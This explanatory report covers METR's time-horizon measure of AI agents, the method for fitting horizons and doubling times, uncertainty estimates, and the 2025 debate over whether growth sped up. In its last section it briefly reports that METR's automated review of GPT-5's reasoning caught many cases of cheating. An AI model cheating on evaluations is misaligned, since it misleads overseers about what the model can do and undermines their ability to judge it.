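# How fast AI agents' time horizons have been doubling, and whether growth has sped up

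## How a time horizon is turned into a doubling time

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and work through a task in many steps. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, and the latest, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. METR first uses an agent's passes and failures to calculate its horizon, then uses a series of horizons to calculate a rate of growth.

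### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks that take from seconds to many hours. In one of the shortest, a person looks at four file names and picks the file most likely to contain a password. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing stock trades, by writing custom code for a graphics processor, takes about eight hours. The people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and have no prior knowledge of the project. METR's page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. An experienced member of the team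 might need far less time.

Several people often attempt the same task, and their times differ a lot. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which for two people means multiplying the times and taking the square root. If one person needs 30 minutes and the other two hours, the task counts as 60 minutes long, compared with 75 under an ordinary average. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* on AXRP, Rein, a METR researcher, explained that METR did not want the much slower attempts to dominate the estimate.

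METR excludes failed attempts altogether, which is more debatable. Kwa and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that contractors could earn more by giving up early and moving on to another task, so many failures had little to do with how hard the task was. They accept that counting only successes probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. For tasks that nobody attempted or finished, METR uses a researcher's estimate.

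Next the agents attempt the same tasks, in the 2025 paper about eight times each. Every run counts as a pass or a failure. Where a task produces a graded score, METR sets a threshold based on human performance and counts anything above it as a pass. The result for each agent is a table of success rates against human times, with high rates on short tasks and low rates on long ones, and through these METR fits a curve:

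p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the human time for the task. The fit estimates h and β for each agent. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and equals one half when x is zero. When a task is as long as h, the two logarithms cancel, so x is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. This makes h the 50% time horizon, which is what "horizon" means whenever no percentage is given.

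The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1, using natural logarithms, its predicted success rate is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. With a β of 2, those rates become 94% and 6%, though the horizon is still 60 minutes. Because the formula uses logarithms, it depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so a task a quarter as long as the horizon is as far from it as a task four times as long. The agents in the 2025 paper were closer to the curve with a β of 1. Their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 80%, were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons.

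METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building a small crossword and building a larger one, so METR weights each task in a family of n by 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which keeps large families from dominating the fit.

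An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's page, it always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. The probability in the formula therefore reflects uncertainty about which task comes up more than luck from one run to the next.

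Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The horizon also does not measure how much of a job AI can automate, because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

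### From horizons to a doubling time

The second step needs only two numbers per model, its horizon and its release date. METR keeps the frontier models, meaning those whose measured horizon was the longest of any model when they came out. It plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, the standard method, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible:

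log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

Each increase of 1 in log₂ h is one doubling of the horizon, so the slope b is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/b days. A straight line on this scale means the horizon grows by the same factor over equal periods of time.

The doubling time can be roughly estimated from just the first and last models in the series. GPT-2, released in February 2019, has a time horizon of about 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days, so it doubled about every 190 days. Kwa and colleagues also used all the frontier models in between and got 207 days in the version of the paper that includes o3.

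Release dates enter only at this step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates each horizon without reference to when the model appeared, so nothing in the first step forces the horizons to grow exponentially. They do have a reservation about the scale, because the regression treats every doubling alike, whether from 4 minutes to 8 or from 4 hours to 8. When they refitted METR's data with a curve that was free to bend, they found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is then a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time in human hours therefore need not mean equal steps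 in ability.

Doubling times are easier to compare when converted to growth per year. If the doubling time is d days, a year contains 365/d doublings, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. For 212 days, the original form of the seven-month estimate, the exponent is 365/212 = 1.72, so the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The table below converts three later estimates in the same way. The 131-day and 89-day figures come from METR's January update (METR, 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, and the 3.6-month figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

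| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 1.7 | about 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | about 7 times | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 3.3 | about 10 times | 102 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 17 times | 295 hours |

A given error in days changes yearly growth more when the doubling time is short, because d is in the denominator of the exponent. Shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 3.6 months, a difference of about three weeks, raises yearly growth from sevenfold to tenfold. Shortening it by about three more weeks, to 89 days, raises yearly growth to seventeenfold. Taking three weeks off 212 days would only raise it from 3.3 to about 3.8 times. Disputes over a few weeks therefore matter more for the recent estimates than they did for the first one.

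Forecasts depend on the rate in the same way. Kwa and colleagues calculated how long it would take to get from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one month of human work, which they count as 167 hours. The horizon has to double about eight times, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If METR had overstated o1's horizon by a factor of two, one more doubling would be needed, which would add 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, that would add 4.8 years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the eight doublings would take about 2.4 years.

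### Why the slope is surer than any one horizon

METR's tasks are a sample of the tasks it might have written, and a different sample would have given different horizons. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to estimate how much the horizons would differ. This method treats the existing data as a stand-in for the wider set of possible tasks and repeatedly draws new samples from it with replacement, so the same item can appear more than once in a sample or not at all.

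METR uses a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the doubling time. In each round, it randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then the agent's recorded runs on those tasks. It fits the logistic curves to the new sample, fits the line through the new horizons, and records the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. The procedure draws whole families first because agents tend to succeed or fail at related tasks together. An agent that can build a three-by-three crossword can probably manage a slightly larger one, so twenty such tasks provide less information than twenty unrelated ones. A bootstrap that ignored this would give intervals that were too narrow.

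The interval around the 207-day doubling time is 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to growth of about 4.6 to 2.9 times per year. It reflects the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, but not other sources of uncertainty, such as which models should be included in the trend line.

Intervals for single models are far wider. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is eleven times the bottom. The slope of a line through such uncertain points can still be known to within 20% or so, because most of the measurement errors are shared by all the models. Two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. If METR happens to have chosen easy ones, every model's measured horizon will be too long. Suppose the true horizons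 of two models are 10 and 40 minutes and the choice of tasks inflates both by half, to 15 and 60 minutes. The second is still four times the first, so there are still two doublings between them. On the logarithmic plot, an error common to all models moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

The intervals around single horizons do not show this. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling assumptions that it bootstraps each model separately, so the intervals for two models can overlap widely even when it is fairly clear which has the longer horizon. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest, though METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

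A November 2026 reanalysis supports this for the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped METR's assumption that the length of each task is known exactly and carried the uncertainty through both steps. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

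An error that grows or shrinks with task length does change the measured doubling time. Long tasks largely determine the horizons of recent models and don't affect those of early ones, so an error confined to long tasks changes the slope of the trend line. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It isn't obvious which direction such an error would go. Leaving out failed attempts tends to make long tasks look too short, and growth too slow. Noise has the opposite effect, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too high. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that the harder tasks went to the stronger professionals, but could not test it without more data from METR. If that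 happened, the recorded times would understate how long those tasks are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

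## March 2025: the estimate of seven months

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the first estimate of the doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They ran 13 language models from 2019 to early 2025 on 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 212 days. OpenAI released o3 a month later, and the estimate fell to 207 days when METR added it to the data. NeurIPS published the revised paper later that year, with the word "Software" added to its title.

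### 170 tasks, from one second to thirty hours

METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark covered what both GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. GPT-2 could answer some questions that take a person two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could finish some jobs that take a person hours.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
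| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research |

HCAST provides most of the range. METR designed the HCAST tasks to be realistic, whereas many benchmark designers pick questions because current models get them wrong. Most of the tasks involve only text, where models are strongest, and a program scores every task.

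One task in RE-Bench is to repair a partly scrambled language model, and another is to turn GPT-2 into a passable chatbot. Such tasks have no set end point, so METR gave people eight hours, told them to score as high as they could, and used the average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours as the pass mark. These people could use AI tools, so the mark may be somewhat too high.

METR wrote SWAA to measure the oldest models, because GPT-3 failed every HCAST task and a model that fails everything has no measurable horizon. The SWAA questions ask which file to open, which team should look into an alert, what a request requires, which word completes a line of code, or what the answer to a sum is. The people who wrote them had not seen any model attempt them. METR started with 71 questions and dropped the five that more than one person got wrong.

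The human data comes from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were attempts at the longer tasks, and 286 of those succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had only a researcher's time estimate. Contractors earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times, and METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks on a purpose-built web page, because the usual set-up adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, far too much for a two-second question.

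Kwa and colleagues also used their method to estimate the time horizon of the human contractors. The result was about an hour and a half, although someone paid to work for up to eight hours ought to have a horizon of around eight hours. They think the estimate is artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up early. Taken at face value, it would have meant that the best models were less than seven months from overtaking skilled professionals.

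### From two seconds to fifty minutes

METR fitted the trend line to the 11 frontier models among the 13. It left out Claude 3 Opus and one version of GPT-4 Turbo, which performed worse than earlier models.

Most of the models ran in the same basic scaffold, but METR gave o1-preview and o1 different ones because those two models handled tools badly. GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work in a scaffold. METR assumed it would fail every HCAST and RE-Bench task because GPT-3, a far stronger model, had failed them all. Leaving out these assumed failures barely changes the results.

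The table below shows ten of the eleven frontier models, along with o3 from the revised version. The last three columns give average success rates on each set.

| Model | Released | Horizon | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 8 seconds | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | under a minute | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 98% | 23% | 0% |
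| GPT-4 (update) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 97% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 100% | 38% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | – | 65% | 40% |

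GPT-3.5 got 95% of the SWAA questions right and 1% of the HCAST tasks. The trend therefore comes almost entirely from SWAA before 2023 and almost entirely from HCAST from GPT-4 onwards. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes, so few tasks fall in between. GPT-3.5's horizon is in this gap, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limits how well they can measure horizons there.

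To find out what had improved, they sorted 31 failed runs from GPT-4 and 32 from o1 by cause. More than a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early or submitting an answer without checking it, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. o1's higher share may only reflect that the tasks it failed were harder.

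### Why o3 moved the estimate by only five days

The original estimate of 212 days has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 170 to 250 days. In the revised version, the interval is 166 to 240 days. The small change may seem odd, because o3's horizon was about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released less than two months earlier.

Release dates explain why o3 has less influence on the slope than GPT-2. In a least-squares fit, a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average date. The average release date of the original eleven models is around the middle of 2023, about two years before o3 and more than four years after GPT-2. Six of the eleven also came out in 2024 or early 2025, close to o3, and together they limit how far o3 can move that end of the line.

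If a model released in April 2025 had a horizon twice as long as the trend line predicted, including it would raise the slope from 1.72 to about 1.76 doublings a year, or one doubling every 207 days. o3 was roughly that far above the line. Because one strong model changes a six-year trend so little, the trend is slow to reflect a change of pace. Kwa and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper that the models of 2024 seemed to be improving faster, but they had too few of them to rule out chance.

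### Would other choices have given another answer?

A 50% success rate is an arbitrary place to measure. The 80% horizons are much shorter, but in the revised data they double every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%. The two horizons are related through β, the steepness of each model's success curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × 4^(−1/β)

If β were identical for every model, both horizons would double at exactly the same rate. Their doubling times differ by three days, which narrows the ratio between the horizons by only about a tenth over the six years. Newer models therefore lose reliability on longer tasks in much the same way as older ones did, and the trend isn't limited to the 50% mark. Comparing the horizons can't reveal errors in the human times or in the choice of tasks, because both horizons come from the same runs and fitted curves.

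Kwa and colleagues also tried fitting different curves to the trend. A straight line through the raw horizons, which would mean adding the same number of minutes each year, fits badly. So does a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. An exponential fits well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96).

The researchers decided against fitting curves with more parameters than an exponential. With data from only 12 models, they expected a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, to fit the noise. An S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential until it starts to level off, so the data could not have shown whether or when growth would slow.

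The high R² is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it looks. If horizons had doubled exactly every eight months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that, a single straight line through the original eleven release dates would still have an R² of about 0.98. The comparison rules out growth that is nowhere near exponential, but it has little power to detect a change of speed in the last year or so of the data.

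In other checks, Kwa and colleagues fit each model's curve with ten combinations of settings, with and without the weights that limit the influence of large task families, and with regularization strengths from 0.01 to 0.2. Regularization here penalizes very steep curves, so β doesn't grow without limit when a model passes every task below a certain length and fails every task above it. The researchers also resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, and multiplied the human times by random errors as large as the real differences between people.

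Kwa and colleagues reported the outcome as the date when the horizon would reach a month of work. The revised version's central estimate is mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Under this analysis, a doubling time much longer than eight months is unlikely. The interval does not account for changes in the future growth rate or differences between the test tasks and real work, which they regard as the larger uncertainties.

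"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reports that the results were "largely robust" to several other changes, including dropping RE-Bench, using only the best or the worst human time for each task, and replacing release dates with estimated training dates. These checks used a slightly earlier version of the analysis. But giving the agents partial credit raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to nearly two hours, and probably exaggerated the slope as well, because graded scores are more common on long tasks.

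### A benchmark where the doubling time was under three months

The largest disagreement with the seven-month estimate came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Its makers had asked programmers to estimate how long each fix would take. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to six models on this benchmark, they got a doubling time of less than three months.

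| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the difference is at the short end of the scale. METR's likely explanation is that the programmers who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified assumed an engineer who already knew the code, while METR's contractors did not know it. Learning the code takes most of the time on a small fix and little of the time on a big one.

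METR tested this on a handful of problems. Four problems labelled as fixes of under 15 minutes took its contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, where the analysis had assumed 3.9. Two problems labelled as taking one to four hours took 132 minutes on average, against an assumed 120. At least by the standard METR uses for its own tasks, the benchmark's times were too short by a factor of about eight for the easy problems and nearly right for the hard ones. The error on the easy problems understates the weaker models' horizons, which makes growth look faster.

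Only six problems were checked, and Kwa and colleagues offer the explanation as a partial one. Still, the case shows how much a doubling time can change when people define "human time" differently for short and long tasks.

### Messier tasks and METR's own code

Real work often comes with vague goals, no clear feedback or limited resources that can't be replaced. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such features and counted how many each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The average was 3.2 and no task had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15 by their estimate. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict.

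On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner half of the tasks. If this holds more widely, messiness shortens time horizons but doesn't change their doubling time. Even the messier tasks were tidy compared with most projects, though, so this result isn't enough to show whether it does.

METR also took a few issues from one of its own software repositories and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The models did roughly as well as their time horizons would predict if task length was measured by the contractors' times, but not if it was measured by the maintainers'. The easiest job for the maintainers, adding short comments to ten files,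 took them under five minutes, but the models failed all 30 runs.

### Predicting the past from recent models

METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench. Just two of the models were from 2023, and the estimated doubling time depended heavily on where the series began. It was about six months for the whole period and about three months for 2024 alone. METR wrote the SWAA questions to extend the series back to earlier models, including GPT-2.

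This provided a way to test the recent trend. If the horizon had been growing at a constant rate all along, a line fitted to the models of 2023 to 2025 without any SWAA data should pass near the older models when extended backwards.

In the first version of the paper, the growth rates for 2023–2025 and 2019–2025 agreed to within 11%. In the revised version, which includes o3, the doubling time is 172 days for the recent period and 207 days for the full period, so recent growth is about 20% faster. Adding o3 changed the recent trend more than the long one because the recent series covers only two years. Kwa and colleagues consider the gap within the margin of error.

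If both lines are extended back from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they are about one and a half doublings apart by February 2019. If the slower line matches GPT-2's measured horizon of two seconds, the faster one gives about 0.7 seconds. That is fairly close for a period in which the horizon grew more than a hundredfold, but it is also the kind of error that a speed-up would produce.

Differences in how tasks were timed may hide part of the gap. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times for SWAA tasks exclude reading the general instructions, and on a task of several hours this reading adds little to the total. The models of 2023, whose horizons were a few minutes, therefore look somewhat better than they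 should compared with both older and newer models. Correcting for this would make estimated growth slower before 2023 and faster afterward, but Kwa and colleagues did not estimate by how much.

### What readers made of it

Until then, people who forecast AI progress had relied heavily on inputs such as training compute, or on scores from benchmarks that models soon outgrew. Others had already suggested rating AI by the length of human tasks. The researcher Richard Ngo had proposed describing an AI by the amount of time within which it outperforms most experts, and Ajeya Cotra's long-range forecasts used a related notion of horizon. Kwa and colleagues added measurements, on a scale wide enough to include both GPT-2 and o1. The newsletter Understanding AI later identified this wide range of task difficulty as the benchmark's advantage over tests whose scores can't be compared.

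In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR also used the result to explain why models that beat experts on exam questions were of little help with ordinary office work. Most jobs consist of long tasks, METR argued, and the best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks of under four minutes but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks of over four hours.

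METR estimated a doubling time of seven months, but it was fairly confident only that the horizon doubles one to four times a year, or every 3 to 12 months. Even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast dates would shift by only about two years.

Some readers were surprised that the trend had stayed so steady while the field changed. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, a few small laboratories worked without much commercial pressure. By 2024 large companies were competing, and models were improving for new reasons, including training them to reason at length. Some readers suspected an error in the data or the method. Others answered that investment, computing power and training efficiency had been rising throughout, and that a logarithmic scale would make uneven growth look steadier.

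The result moved forecasts in both directions. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the study, wrote that it had helped to push back his median estimate for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs, from about three years away to about four, and had made him more certain. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called it probably the most important single piece of evidence about when AI would match people at everything. But he expected each doubling to come sooner than the last, which in a rough calculation brought the date forward to 2028. He reasoned that an AI able to do any ten-year task would hardly need four more doublings to do a 160-year one. Kwa and colleagues similarly note in the paper that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. They left this out of their forecast because they couldn't tell from the data how quickly the doublings should shorten.

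Lovely (2025), in *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks*, reported in *Nature* that some researchers were wary of the long-term predictions. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis went further in *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus). They praised the paper's tasks and caution but argued that the graph's vertical axis made little sense. They said one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that takes 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 succeeds half the time on both. They also objected that METR, in its posts, and the many people who shared the graph had presented a finding about software as one about AI in general.

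Kwa and colleagues largely agree with the objection as it applies to the level of time horizons, which they say may differ by a large constant factor between fields of work. Such a factor would not change the doubling time. The objection does apply to the doubling time if short and long tasks differ in kind. In this data they partly do, since every task under 30 seconds comes from SWAA. One reader checked how well human time predicts difficulty within each task set and found an R² of 0.27 in SWAA and 0.48 in HCAST, well below the value for all tasks together. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens over a narrower range of lengths. But part of the apparent effect of length may really be a difference between quick questions and agentic work.

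There is less dispute that the result is about software. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives the example of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. People often solve these in a few minutes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve almost none of them. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI*, horizons can differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so it is unsurprising that many tasks that take people well under an hour had not been automated.

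Despite all this, the graph became a standard reference. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, called it a bellwether of AI progress but argued that its design was not good enough for that role. By May 2026 the measured horizons had reached about sixteen hours, and Marcus was still arguing against the graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

The suite also had few tasks at any given length, because METR had chosen them to cover everything from seconds to many hours. This weakness mattered more as models improved. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks take people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models reached in 2025.

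## March to December 2025: the estimate of about four months

In the abstract of their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of seven months but added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". They had noticed that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lay above the trend line for all frontier models since 2019. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the doubling as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". Opinion about the four-month figure changed several times during the rest of 2025 as new models were released.

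### Five models from 2024

In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks doubled every 143 days among models released in 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows about sixfold a year, compared with 3.4-fold at a doubling time of 207 days. The same fit in the first version gave 104 days, or about elevenfold growth a year. The 2024 estimate changed by 39 days between the two versions, while the six-year estimate changed by only five. The addition of o3 shouldn't have caused the 39-day change, because o3 came out in 2025.

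The fit used very little data. The first version includes six frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and the revised version includes seven. Five of those seven were released between May and December 2024, and the other two are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had much less confidence in this recent trend than in the long-term one.

With so few points, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which model the series starts with. GPT-4o, the first of the five, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, barely longer than the 8.6 minutes of the GPT-4 update released six months earlier. The horizon doubled about every 98 days from GPT-4o to o1, compared with about every 180 days from the GPT-4 update to o1. Either figure could be taken as the pace of 2024, but only the slower one includes the six months when the horizon barely grew. Growth will look fast in a series that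 starts just after a pause, and we can't tell from that series whether the pace has changed or the models are catching up after the pause.

Kwa and colleagues still found a gap between the recent models and the long-run trend line when they gave the agents partial credit, but they left a formal test for a change in slope to future work.

Forecasts depended heavily on the choice of trend. In its March announcement, METR calculated that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data would bring forward the forecast date of a one-month horizon by about 2.5 years. The paper's central estimate for that date was late 2029 at the time. On the faster trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, and after METR added o3, half fell in late 2026 and 2027. METR kept seven months as its main estimate of the doubling time but acknowledged reasons to expect recent trends to predict the future better than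 pre-2024 trends.

### Seventy days on SWE-bench Verified

The shortest doubling time in the paper, around 70 days, comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. This estimate covers late 2023 and 2024 and would mean growth of about 37-fold a year. If it were right, even a four-month doubling time would be far too long.

Kwa and colleagues distrust the 70-day doubling time because the benchmark's labels give far shorter times for the easy problems than METR's contractors took. METR timed its contractors on six of the problems. According to the labels, the longer problems took 31 times as long as the shorter ones, or about five doublings. According to the contractors' times, they took four times as long, or two doublings. If the labels stretch the whole scale by the same amount, a doubling time of 70 days on the benchmark's scale corresponds to about 170 days on METR's.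 Six problems are too few to make 170 days a serious estimate, but they do show that the 70-day figure offers little independent support for a speed-up on METR's tasks.

### Why o3 lay above the line

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April 2025. METR estimated o3's horizon at about an hour and a half, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the forum discussion under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, METR's staff said that both figures came from an updated version of HCAST, and that they had also run o3 on the original version to place it on the trend line. The revised paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes.

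In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues also report that o3 lies above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). If o3 followed the old trend with only the usual scatter, a gap this large would appear about six times in a thousand. The result held up when they changed the scoring, but they concluded only that it "may imply" a faster trend in 2024 and early 2025.

The test concerns a single model, which could lie above the trend line for several reasons. Growth may have sped up in 2024, the horizon may have jumped once with o3 and then kept growing at the old rate, or o3 may have happened to suit METR's tasks. Part of o3's gain came from RE-Bench, which has only seven tasks. Its success rate there was 40%, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the much larger HCAST, the rate rose from 58% to 65%.

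The p-value probably also overstates the evidence. If the deviations of the twelve frontier models in the data are independent, there is about a 7% chance that at least one model would lie this far from the line by luck. They probably aren't independent, because models released close together rely on similar training methods and tend to be above or below the line together. The result is still reasonable evidence that something had lifted o3 above the old trend, but METR needed more models to find out whether the slope had changed.

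### The releases of 2025

tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded METR's results as they came out. The table shows the horizons as first reported. METR re-estimated many of them in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Developer | Released in 2025 | First reported horizon | Ratio to previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April | 1 hour 32 minutes | 1.7 |
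| o4-mini | OpenAI | April | 1 hour 18 minutes | 0.8 (of o3) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 1 hour 50 minutes | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September | 1 hour 53 minutes | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 |

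Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the longest horizon doubled 2.4 times. Two releases, o3 and Opus 4.5, account for about two thirds of that growth. In the seven months between them, each new record was only about a fifth longer than the last. Estimates of the pace made just after either jump were therefore very different from those made in the summer or autumn.

The confidence intervals were much wider than most of these steps. GPT-5's ran from 1 hour to 4 hours 30 minutes, METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and Opus 4.5's ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A horizon of three hours falls within all three. Comparisons between the models are more certain than this overlap suggests, but an increase of a fifth is still too small to measure well.

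Scoring details could also change the apparent pace. METR's automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). One participant in tdko's thread pointed out that GPT-5's horizon could have been 161 minutes without "spurious failures", runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Growth from o3's 92 minutes to GPT-5's official 137 minutes implies a doubling time of about 197 days, while growth to 161 minutes implies about 140 days. The 140-day figure adjusts only GPT-5's score, though o3 may also have had spurious failures.

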